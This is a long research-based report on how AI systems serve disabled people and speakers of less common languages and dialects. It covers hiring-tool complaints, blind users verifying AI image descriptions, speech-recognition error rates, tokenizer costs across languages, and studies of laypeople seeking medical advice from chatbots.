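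A year after warning Intuit's accessibility team that the platform might exclude disabled applicants, she asked for a human captioner. Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in the software, but when the interview began she found no such option. She relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. An email the following month advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

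The complaint argues that D.K. could not be sure what the questions were. It also argues that HireVue's software probably transcribed her speech badly and then scored the faulty transcript. The next section covers how well such software recognises deaf speech. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI assessment. Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

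If HireVue is right, the second argument largely fails. D.K.'s belief that software wrote the feedback rests on the email's return address and generic wording. The argument about captions would still hold, because a deaf applicant needs to know the question whether a person or software scores the answer. The groups took the case to Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in March 2025. Public Justice, one of the groups, gives no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and none appears to have become public by December 2026.

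A newer complaint concerns a test that applicants may be able to operate without difficulty. In October the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights department to investigate Criteria Corporation, whose product Emotify has candidates match faces to emotions. The ACLU argues that the task closely resembles a diagnostic test for autism and may screen out autistic people who could do the job. The department has yet to rule, and the announcement includes no figures on how autistic candidates score.

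### What blind people have gained

Many blind people have benefited a good deal from AI products, even some with poor interfaces. The accessibility specialist Léonie Watson says that until recently, if a screen reader could not read a PDF, the only workaround was software that extracted the raw text, which she calls a "blunt instrument". Now a blind person can upload the document to a chatbot and ask for the part they need. She adds that summaries can help neurodivergent people who struggle with long or abstract texts.

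In *Innovation for Access*, a further analysis of the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) found that 79% of the blind and low-vision participants used AI to describe images or read text aloud, about half of them every day. Privacy is part of the appeal. Among all users of such descriptions, 60% would rather have AI read a sensitive document than ask a person if the tool neither saved nor shared the images, but only 17% of disabled users would if the images went to a technology company. In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people and found that AI was beginning to replace requests for help, such as asking a relative to read a label.

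Some disabled people have used AI coding tools to build accessible apps, or to add features that companies had refused to provide. In *Band-aid accessibility*, Eggert supports anyone who does this, and notes that many screen-reader users feel for the first time that they can solve such problems themselves. But Eggert, who reviews websites for a living, worries about who will maintain these apps, what the AI tools will cost, and whether companies will take this as an excuse to do less. The worry seems reasonable, because a blind programmer who repairs a bank's website for personal use has done the bank's work, and other blind customers still can't use the site.

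AI assistance also fails blind users in ways that sighted users would barely notice. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a user who told ChatGPT they were blind and asked how to share an Excel document using a screen reader. ChatGPT told them to "click the green button". When an assistant describes a button that does not exist, a sighted person can usually see the mistake at a glance, but a blind person may have to search the whole screen before concluding the instructions were wrong. AI that operates the computer itself could avoid this problem, but it is not yet dependable. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) cites a three-week diary study of eight blind users in which the best model completed 52.5% of their commands.

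### Checking a description without seeing the image

A blind person who doubts an AI description of a picture often has nothing else to go on, whereas a sighted person can look at the picture. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about how they check AI results. Participants experimented with the tools to learn where they failed, used their other senses, compared results from different devices, and asked sighted people about the things that mattered most. All of these methods have limits. A person can tell by touch that a package is a tube but not what the label says, and asking a sighted person means giving up the independence that made the tool attractive.

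Later work has tried to make checking easier. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) proposes showing blind users where descriptions of the same image differ, to make them more sceptical. If one description gives a dose as 5 mg and another as 50 mg, the user knows to ask someone. But two models can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a description is right than disagreement is that one is wrong.

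Another approach is to question the AI. In *ADCanvas* (2026), blind creators used an assistant to write audio descriptions for videos. One heard the assistant mention a microwave that was missing from the script, asked whether it was visible at that moment, and learned that it was not. Of the assistant's 68 answers to questions about what the videos showed, four contained false information, and the creators had no sure way of telling which four.

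Users need to know which AI descriptions to doubt, since someone who distrusts all of them loses most of the benefit. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), summarising earlier studies, notes that blind users sometimes treat AI as more reliable than it is, and that some systems explain their results with heatmaps, which a blind person cannot see.

Undetected errors appear to do harm. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 21% of blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest the difference may arise because blind users cannot check the image and may rely on descriptions for more serious matters, such as medicine and money. Another likely reason is that they use descriptions much more often. About half do so daily, compared with 9% of sighted users, so they would meet more errors even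 if the descriptions were equally reliable for both groups. The survey cannot separate these effects.

Disabled participants also rated AI descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled participants did, but rated AI captions as less accurate. The foundation's researchers take this as a sign that disabled people notice errors more easily in captions than in descriptions. Blind users may also judge a description more kindly because they compare it with having none. One participant asked an AI for the directions on a tube of skin medication and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. They caught the mistake because the answer was absurd. A wrong but plausible number of daily applications would have been much harder to catch.

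### What the law requires

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It requires that disabled people can perceive, operate and understand certain consumer products and services, including computers, phones, e-books, banking and online shopping. The act has no special rules for chatbots. A bank's chatbot falls under it as part of the banking service, and a chatbot sold to consumers online probably does too, at least for the pages where people sign up and pay. Very small service firms are exempt, and larger ones can argue that a change would be a disproportionate burden. Some service contracts made before the act applied can continue unchanged until June 2030.

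In the United States, the rules depend on who runs the system. Federal agencies, including the Social Security Administration, must follow Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which uses WCAG 2.0, published in 2008. WCAG had no criterion on status messages until version 2.1 in 2018, so the version federal agencies must meet has no specific rule on announcing a chatbot's reply.

In 2024 the Justice Department issued a rule requiring state and local governments' websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, including any parts that a contractor supplies. The department has since postponed the deadline for governments serving 50,000 people or more from April 2026 to 26 April 2027, and the deadline for smaller governments to 26 April 2028.

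The Americans with Disabilities Act bars private businesses from discriminating against disabled customers, but it sets no technical standard for their websites, and courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that exist only online. Employers have clearer duties. They must make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, and they may not use a test that screens out disabled people unless it is related to the job. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI and discrimination after President Trump returned to office, but as HR Dive reported, the law still applies, and an employer can be liable even if another company built the AI tool it uses.

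## Speech recognition and language barriers

People who can operate an AI system also need it to recognise what they say or write. Speech software may mishear people with a stutter or an unfamiliar accent. It may also mishear deaf people, as D.K.'s complaint against Intuit alleged. A model can mishandle written requests in languages that were rare in its training data.

### How speech becomes text

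A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. Software cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and calculates how much energy each slice has at each frequency. A neural network turns these measurements into text, and in many voice systems a separate model then answers the text. If the text doesn't match what the person said, the second model may correctly answer a question the person didn't ask.

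*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs of speech recogniser. The simplest matches sounds to letters without using information about which words usually go together. The second, used in OpenAI's free speech recogniser Whisper, predicts each piece of text from the sound and the text it has already produced. The newest passes the processed sound to a large language model already trained on a large amount of text. Using information about which words are likely helps when a sound is unclear, but it also makes it possible for the software to write a fluent sentence that nobody said.

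Researchers usually measure the accuracy of speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a patient tells a clinic's phone line, "Please move my appointment to Thursday morning", and the software transcribes this as "Please remove my appointment Thursday morning". It has substituted one word and dropped another. The patient spoke seven words, so the word error rate is 2/7, or about 29%.

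If the software had written "Please move the appointment to Thursday mornings", the error rate would be the same, but the patient would keep the appointment. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) gives a case where Whisper gets a 33% error rate for writing "20" instead of "twenty" in the phrase "twenty percent environmental". The error rate is still useful for comparing groups of speakers, as long as the software makes similar kinds of mistakes for each group.

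Current speech recognition systems make very few errors under good conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested several on 107 people reading a passage in a soundproofed studio, and found error rates between 0.8% and 2.5%. When the same people whispered the passage, one version of Whisper's error rate rose from 1.5% to 11.5%, mostly because it missed words. These errors could affect someone who has lost their voice, or who doesn't want others to overhear a medical question.

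### Accents and dialects

The best-known evidence of unequal error rates comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on almost 20 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a large gap. If a transcript with an error rate above 50% counts as useless, 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers' clips were useless, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

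The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar could not explain it. The researchers concluded that the gap came from how the software processed sounds. Dialect seemed to matter too. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few features of African American English, and the software's median error rate for them was 20%, close to its rates for white speakers in California.

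Speech recognition software now makes far fewer errors, but it still makes more for Black speakers than for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine freely available models on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences aloud. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine. On the most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the rate was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The gap was smaller on Whisper's largest version, at 10.3% and 9.4%, mainly because it was much less accurate than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B for white speakers.

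Qwen's error rate is less than 6 percentage points higher for Black speakers than for white speakers, compared with a gap of 16 points in 2020. But the ratio between the two error rates has grown from just under two to one to three to one. Some of the improvement comes from easier material, because people speak more clearly when they read aloud than in an interview. For someone dictating a message, the number of errors matters most, and it has probably fallen a good deal. The ratio may matter more when people compete, for example if an employer's software scores transcripts of job interviews.

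Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that large language models make speech recognition less fair across ethnic groups, which was a possible concern because they learn mostly from standard written English. Among the reasonably accurate speech recognition models, the one with the smallest ratio between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups used a large language model.

Indian and African accents were the hardest for every model. Qwen's error rate was 7.8% for Indian accents and 4.6% for Canadian ones. Moderate background noise raised the rate for Indian accents to 11.3% but did not raise the rate for Canadian accents. On Indian-accented English, Whisper's largest version had an error rate of 19%, compared with 13.2% for its medium-sized version. About half of the largest version's errors were inserted words. It also transcribed one speaker's "just grow sea monkeys" as "just go and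 see what happens". Switching to a larger model may therefore make a service worse for some users, even if its average accuracy improves.

Regional accents within a country also cause recognition errors. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), which concerns public services in the United Kingdom, found an error rate of 3.6% on a standard set of recordings and higher rates for speakers from north-east and south-east Scotland. The researchers caution that differences in how people wrote the reference transcripts may explain part of the gap.

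Tests on clean recordings probably understate the problem. *Decoding disparities* used conversations between nurses and patients at home, and the average error rate was 59% for Amazon's general service and 84% for Whisper. Every system tested did better for white patients than for Black patients. Transcripts with error rates this high could not safely go into a medical record, though newer software would presumably do better.

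### Stuttering, dysarthria and deaf speech

Toyin and colleagues tested 11 freely available models on interviews with people who stutter. Measured against what the speakers meant to say, the best model had an error rate of 13.9%, and Whisper had 16.1%. Drawn-out sounds caused few errors, but repeated words and fragments caused many. When one person said "I had therapy", repeating the start of "therapy" several times, the best model wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat".

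Someone dictating a letter wants the software to leave out repetitions, while a speech therapist needs it to keep them. The model that was best at keeping them ranked fifth at leaving them out. A published ranking based on only one kind of transcript could lead a buyer to choose the wrong product.

Dysarthria is unclear speech caused by damage to the nerves or muscles that control speaking, for example after a stroke or in cerebral palsy. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on 732 recorded phrases and sentences.

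| Severity of dysarthria | Speakers | Error rate, best service | Error rate, worst service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

People with mild dysarthria can probably use voice software much as others do. For those with severe dysarthria, every service got at least half the words wrong. Some of them also have limited use of their hands and would gain the most from voice control. The figures are only a rough guide because there were so few speakers. Error rates varied even among the four severe cases, with one speaker averaging 49% and another 78%.

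Some of these errors occurred because OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can process sound directly, sometimes treated severe dysarthria as a foreign language. Instructing it to transcribe the speech as English, word for word, reduced its error rate on severe cases from 60% to 53%. Similar instructions did not consistently help Google's Gemini models and sometimes made their transcriptions worse.

Studies seem to disagree about how well speech recognition works for deaf speakers. *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance* (Zhao, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and found an average error rate of 52.6% for 24 deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, compared with 5% for nine hearing speakers. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (DeVries, Okosi and colleagues, 2026), 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people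 gave spoken commands to Amazon's Alexa, which made no errors for half of them. Two had an error rate of 100% and often could not wake the device. The others had rates from 0.6% to 31%.

Much of the difference probably comes from who took part and what they said. DeVries and colleagues recruited people who used speech in everyday life or were interested in using it with a voice assistant. Commands such as setting a timer are also short and predictable. Zhao and colleagues included people who mainly sign and whose speech is hard for listeners to follow. The error rate was 86% for the speakers who were hardest to understand and 9.5% for the easiest. Knowing only that someone has a deaf accent is therefore of little use in predicting whether they can use a voice system.

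Some deaf people may be excluded from using voice assistants only because they expect not to be understood. Several participants were surprised that Alexa understood them, and one realised they might have been able to use their own device at home all along.

### What repeated errors do to the speaker

In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) studied how people feel when a machine keeps getting their words wrong, which word error rates don't measure. Their experiment included 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice technology. Each person joined a video call and made 14 requests to what they believed was a new voice assistant, but the researchers had scripted the replies and played them in a computer-generated voice.

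The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to a version of the assistant that got five of the 14 replies wrong (35.7%), and the rest to a version that got one wrong (7.1%). In the first version, the assistant played Adele's "Hello" when people asked for Lionel Richie's, and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. The errors were scripted, so they did not depend on how participants spoke.

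Black participants who encountered more errors felt more self-conscious, had lower mood and self-esteem, and thought less well of their own social group. White participants did not react this way. Black participants rated the error-prone assistant 4.46 on average and the better one 5.30, a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment. White participants rated the error-prone assistant slightly higher than the better one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

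Because participants were assigned at random, it is hard to attribute the effect to anything but the errors. The errors probably had this effect because being misheard reminds many Black Americans of other occasions when people have treated their way of speaking as inferior. But the participants were mostly young, and the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts because they answered the questions straight after the session. The researchers also took the higher error rate from Koenecke and colleagues' per-word figure and applied it to whole replies. An assistant can get a word wrong and still do what the person asked, so even in 2020 the real failure rate may have been lower. The result is strong evidence that frequent failures hurt some people more than others, but not that current assistants fail that often.

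### Why some languages need more tokens

People who type avoid these problems but may face others. A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Developers usually choose the tokens by running a program on a large sample of text. The program starts with bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until it reaches a set number of tokens. Samples contain a lot of English, so common English words become single tokens, while words in languages that are less common in the sample stay in pieces. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, also starts at a disadvantage because each character takes three bytes, while an English letter takes one.

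Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) studied 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more to use OpenAI's models through its API and got worse results. These speakers also tended to live in places where the API was less affordable.

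The gap is now smaller for many languages on some systems. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, ran the same news texts in different languages through widely used models' tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and counted the tokens. The table shows how many tokens each language needed for every token needed in English.

| Language | OpenAI o200k | Google Gemma 3 | Alibaba Qwen3 | Mistral Tekken |
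|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

Suppose a charity wants a model to read a report that takes 100,000 tokens in English. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the English version costs 20 cents. Serval assumes that Gemini splits text as Gemma 3 does. If so, a Khmer translation takes 243,000 tokens. Google charges $4 per million for requests above 200,000 tokens, so the Khmer version costs 97 cents, almost five times as much.

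The translation also takes up more of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A 128,000-token window fits the whole English report, but it holds only as much Khmer text as would take about 53,000 tokens in English, so the charity would have to split the translation into two parts.

The extra cost falls first on developers, since most people who use a chatbot app never pay by the token. Developers may pass the cost on or decide that a service in Khmer is not worth offering. Free models that schools can run on their own computers avoid per-token charges but can need even more tokens for the same text. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 pieces of programming help into Bengali, which took 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer but about 4.5 times as many with two older free models. Yoruba, which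 uses the Latin alphabet with extra marks, needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o, more than Bengali, though the researchers checked the Yoruba translations less thoroughly.

Developers can reduce these differences in how many tokens languages need. When Serval built small test tokenizers without any French text, French needed about 82% more tokens than English. When a quarter of the text was French, it needed 17% more. But a tokenizer has room for a limited number of tokens, and one that Serval designed for French needed 30% to 38% more tokens for Spanish and German than Mistral's tokenizer. Serval works for the company that developed the French tokenizer, but reports this drawback openly.

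### Worse answers in other languages and dialects

More tokens do not necessarily mean worse answers, so researchers have to test answer quality separately. The best models now score only slightly lower in many languages than in English. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a test of models in Southeast Asian languages, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 on mathematics in English and 96.4 in languages with little training text. Its score dropped by less than half a point on science questions, but from 87.9 to 81.7 on questions about a passage. Models that anyone can download did much worse in these languages.

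*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by having them translate text through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on widely written languages and 79.4 on rarer ones. OpenAI's free GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. People who rely on a free model because of its price or a poor connection may therefore lose far more by using a rarer language than people with access to the best models.

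Longer tasks also reveal gaps that short questions can miss. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) gave AI agents the same tasks in English and ten other languages, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at least once on 82.7% of tasks in English and 73.6% in the other languages. The gap grew from 9.1 to 17.5 points when it had to succeed on all three attempts. This consistency matters because people usually cannot run a task three times and pick the right result. Faulty translations of the tasks may account for some of the gap.

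AI systems can have difficulty with written dialects of a single language. Koenecke and colleagues found that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, treated "he a pastor", a normal sentence in African American English, as much less likely than "he's a pastor". This result is weak evidence about current chatbots, which can usually interpret such a sentence. A separate risk, covered in a later section, is that some models give worse answers to users described as less educated or foreign.

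### Who the improvements reach

The number of languages that speech software covers has grown quickly. Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on recordings in 96 languages besides English, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025). Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) covers more than 1,600, including Yanomamö, spoken in the Amazon, and Liberian English. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are still not covered, though many of those have few speakers. Text chatbots have no such fixed limit and will attempt almost any written language, so a count of supported languages is a poor guide to how well they work.

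Speech can also let people who cannot read or type use an AI system. In India, people can ask the WhatsApp chatbot Jugalbandi about government programmes aloud in several Indian languages and hear the answer. This could be a large benefit, because a person who cannot read a form gains more from a spoken answer than someone who could have looked it up. But people who cannot read also cannot check a transcript, so they may not notice that the software has answered a different question. A service could reduce this risk by repeating the request aloud before acting on it.

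Better training data has already improved speech recognition for people with speech disabilities. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025), based at the University of Illinois, collects recordings from people whose disabilities affect their voices, and invited 22 teams to build recognisers with them. The winning team's recogniser had error rates of about 6% and 8% on two tests, compared with 15% and 18% for existing free software. Commercial services may be improving too. Earlier studies often found error rates above 30% for moderate dysarthria and 60% for severe, while the best services Alsayegh and Masood tested had rates of 18% and 52%. The studies used different recordings, so only the improvement for moderate cases looks large enough to trust.

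When general speech recognition software fails, training it on one person's voice can help a great deal. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), a medium-sized version of Whisper had a word error rate of 49% for a man named Paulo and got 26% of characters wrong. After training on 765 sentences he had recorded, the large version got about 5% of characters wrong. In *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025), the training happens gradually during a conversation. Hearing people correct the captions, and the deaf speaker then records a few short phrases chosen from the errors. In an early test, four rounds of this cut the error rate from 53% to 27%.

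The gaps are shrinking, but unevenly. People with mild dysarthria and speakers of widely written languages can already get good results from the best systems. Black Americans and people with Indian accents encounter fewer errors than they used to, but still more than other speakers. Progress is slowest for people with severe speech disabilities and for those who use small languages on free models. Training a system on a person's own voice could help many people with severe speech disabilities, but recording hundreds of sentences is hard for someone who finds speaking tiring, and most people would need technical help to use the recordings.

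## Why people fail to get correct answers from capable models

Even a system that processes every word correctly depends on what the person chose to tell it. Elicitation means getting a model to do something it is able to do, through what one tells it and how one follows up. The best evidence on how people fail at this comes from medicine, where researchers can compare what a model can answer correctly with what its users learn from it.

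### What elicitation involves

Suppose a tenant in England has moved out and her landlord is keeping the deposit. To get help from a chatbot, she first has to know what it can do. If she thinks of it as a search engine, she may type "can landlord keep deposit" and never learn that it could read her lease and draft a letter.

She then has to choose what to tell it. She describes a stain on the carpet but doesn't mention that the landlord never registered the deposit with an official protection scheme, because she doesn't know that landlords must. The failure to register matters more than the stain, since it may entitle her to compensation.

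The chatbot gives sensible advice about stains. Nothing in the reply is wrong, so she has to notice for herself that something is missing and ask a follow-up question such as "What else would you need to know?" If the next reply lists six options, she still has to pick the right one, and the compensation claim may be fifth, below a suggestion to write the landlord a polite email.

Most of this is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject, because knowing which facts matter is a large part of expertise. A good housing lawyer would ask about the deposit scheme in the first few minutes.

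### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people get correct answers from LLMs when they need medical advice. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten invented scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

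Participants had to choose a level of care on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that would count as relevant.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

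The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Model alone | In conversation with a user | In the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases when working alone, and in about 69 when talking to people. Fewer than 35 of the final answers included one. So in about 26 of 100 cases, the model failed to name a relevant condition that it would have named alone, and in at least 34 more, it named one but the final answer left it out.

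The control group named a relevant condition in about 47% of their answers, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and their odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using models. They were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that doctors call red flags. The trial can't show why, but one possibility is that an NHS page lists symptoms for readers to check themselves against, so they don't have to know in advance which ones matter.

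The models made no measurable difference to the level of care people chose. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average, and were much less reliable at this than at naming conditions.

The researchers' scoring probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalised. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the researchers scored the control group the same way, so the scoring is unlikely to explain why people did better without a model.

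### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues closely read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which would have pointed towards gallstones.

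Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left little room for other explanations. One user deliberately withheld information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. This can be a sensible way to check an answer, but it makes a good first answer less likely.

The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model wrote almost entirely about a minor detail in the user's message, once the words "Saudi Arabia". Another response recommended calling part of a US phone number and also the Australian emergency number, though the participants were in the UK.

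Two people using GPT-4o described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in nearly the same words. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers treat this as an example of models responding inconsistently to similar messages, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of such a bleed. The other person had still mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which should have been enough for a warning, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

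People often failed to pick the right condition even when a model suggested it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions. When asked to justify their choices, two users seemed to have judged the model as they would a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

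*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) offers another sign that people without medical training find it hard to tell good answers from worse ones. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The doctors saw clear differences between the three and rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three about equally. The groups were very small, and the doctors found few invented facts in any of the replies.

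Some conversations in the Oxford trial went well. In one, Llama 3 at first misread a person's description of kidney-stone pain, but the person redirected it and reached the right conclusion. But participants did not seem to notice the failures. Those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though the control group had done better without one.

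### Exam scores and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% needed to pass, but their scores had little connection with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

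The second test used simulated users, language models that play the part of a human user. GPT-4o acted as the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use simple language and show no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%, doing better than real people on both.

Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. Where simulated patients chose the right care 10 percentage points more often, real people did so only 2 to 3 points more often, and for Command R+ even this weak link could be due to chance. There was no link for naming conditions. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right care all ten times or never. A later section discusses what this means for safety testing.

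### Whether the result still holds

The models in the trial date from 2024. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at health questions than the one tested, which the company has since phased out. This is very likely true, but it only partly addresses the finding. The old models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could hardly have improved that result. It could help more with choosing the right care, which the models on their own got wrong in more than 40% of cases. Otherwise, a newer model will help mainly if it asks better questions or makes the important part of its reply harder to miss.

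The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 for taking part, so some may have put in less effort than they would for their own health. A real patient can also say where it hurts without rereading a scenario. But real patients may be frightened or in pain, and they have to work out for themselves which sensations are worth mentioning. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which many people can recognise or look up, and a model might be more useful for a rare disease.

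Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial run from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, compared AI help with ordinary internet searches among 6,360 people. It ended in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be public yet.

### Models that ask questions first

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, doctors reached the final diagnosis in 66 cases just by reading the referral letter and questioning the patient. An AI system could conduct the same sort of interview.

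In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google tested this on people with real symptoms. They randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots. The basic version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two versions worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask, and two chose their own questions.

The researchers then compared the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses with the one that participants said a clinician had given them. All four versions that asked questions were more accurate than the basic one, by about 28% on average. The standard medical questions led to slightly higher accuracy than the chatbot's own (77.5% compared with 72.1%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Doctors who read the same conversations and wrote their own lists of diagnoses were less accurate than the chatbot,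 although they might have done better if they had asked the questions themselves.

This is good evidence that an interview helps a model get the information it needs. But only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong. The results also cover only people who finished a conversation, so the benefit across everyone who started would be smaller if long interviews made some people quit. Most importantly, the researchers scored the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, more correct answers were lost after the model had suggested them than before, and an interview does not obviously prevent that.

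Newer models still tend to give advice before asking enough questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 with four scripted patients who open with short, misspelled messages that play down the problem. One writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" without mentioning that they have diabetes and skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal.

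In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Many of these replies also asked questions, but a person who feels ill may stop reading after the advice to eat toast and bananas. The models were more careful with a patient who wrote "chest hurt", presumably because chest pain sounds alarming. Every model recognised the risk once a patient revealed the dangerous facts.

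The researchers then added an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice, without including any medical facts about the four cases. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice, but the models still did not reliably ask the right questions. In a version where a simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about, none of the three models with the instruction found out about the diabetes before the script disclosed it, while one of the three without it did. All of them found out that a patient with a sore calf had just taken a long car journey, which raises the risk of a blood clot.

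With four patients and one run per model, these figures can't show how often such failures happen in practice. Hua and colleagues say their cases do not show that chatbots usually miss emergencies, since the final advice was mostly cautious. The test does show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still not ask for the fact it needs to apply that knowledge.

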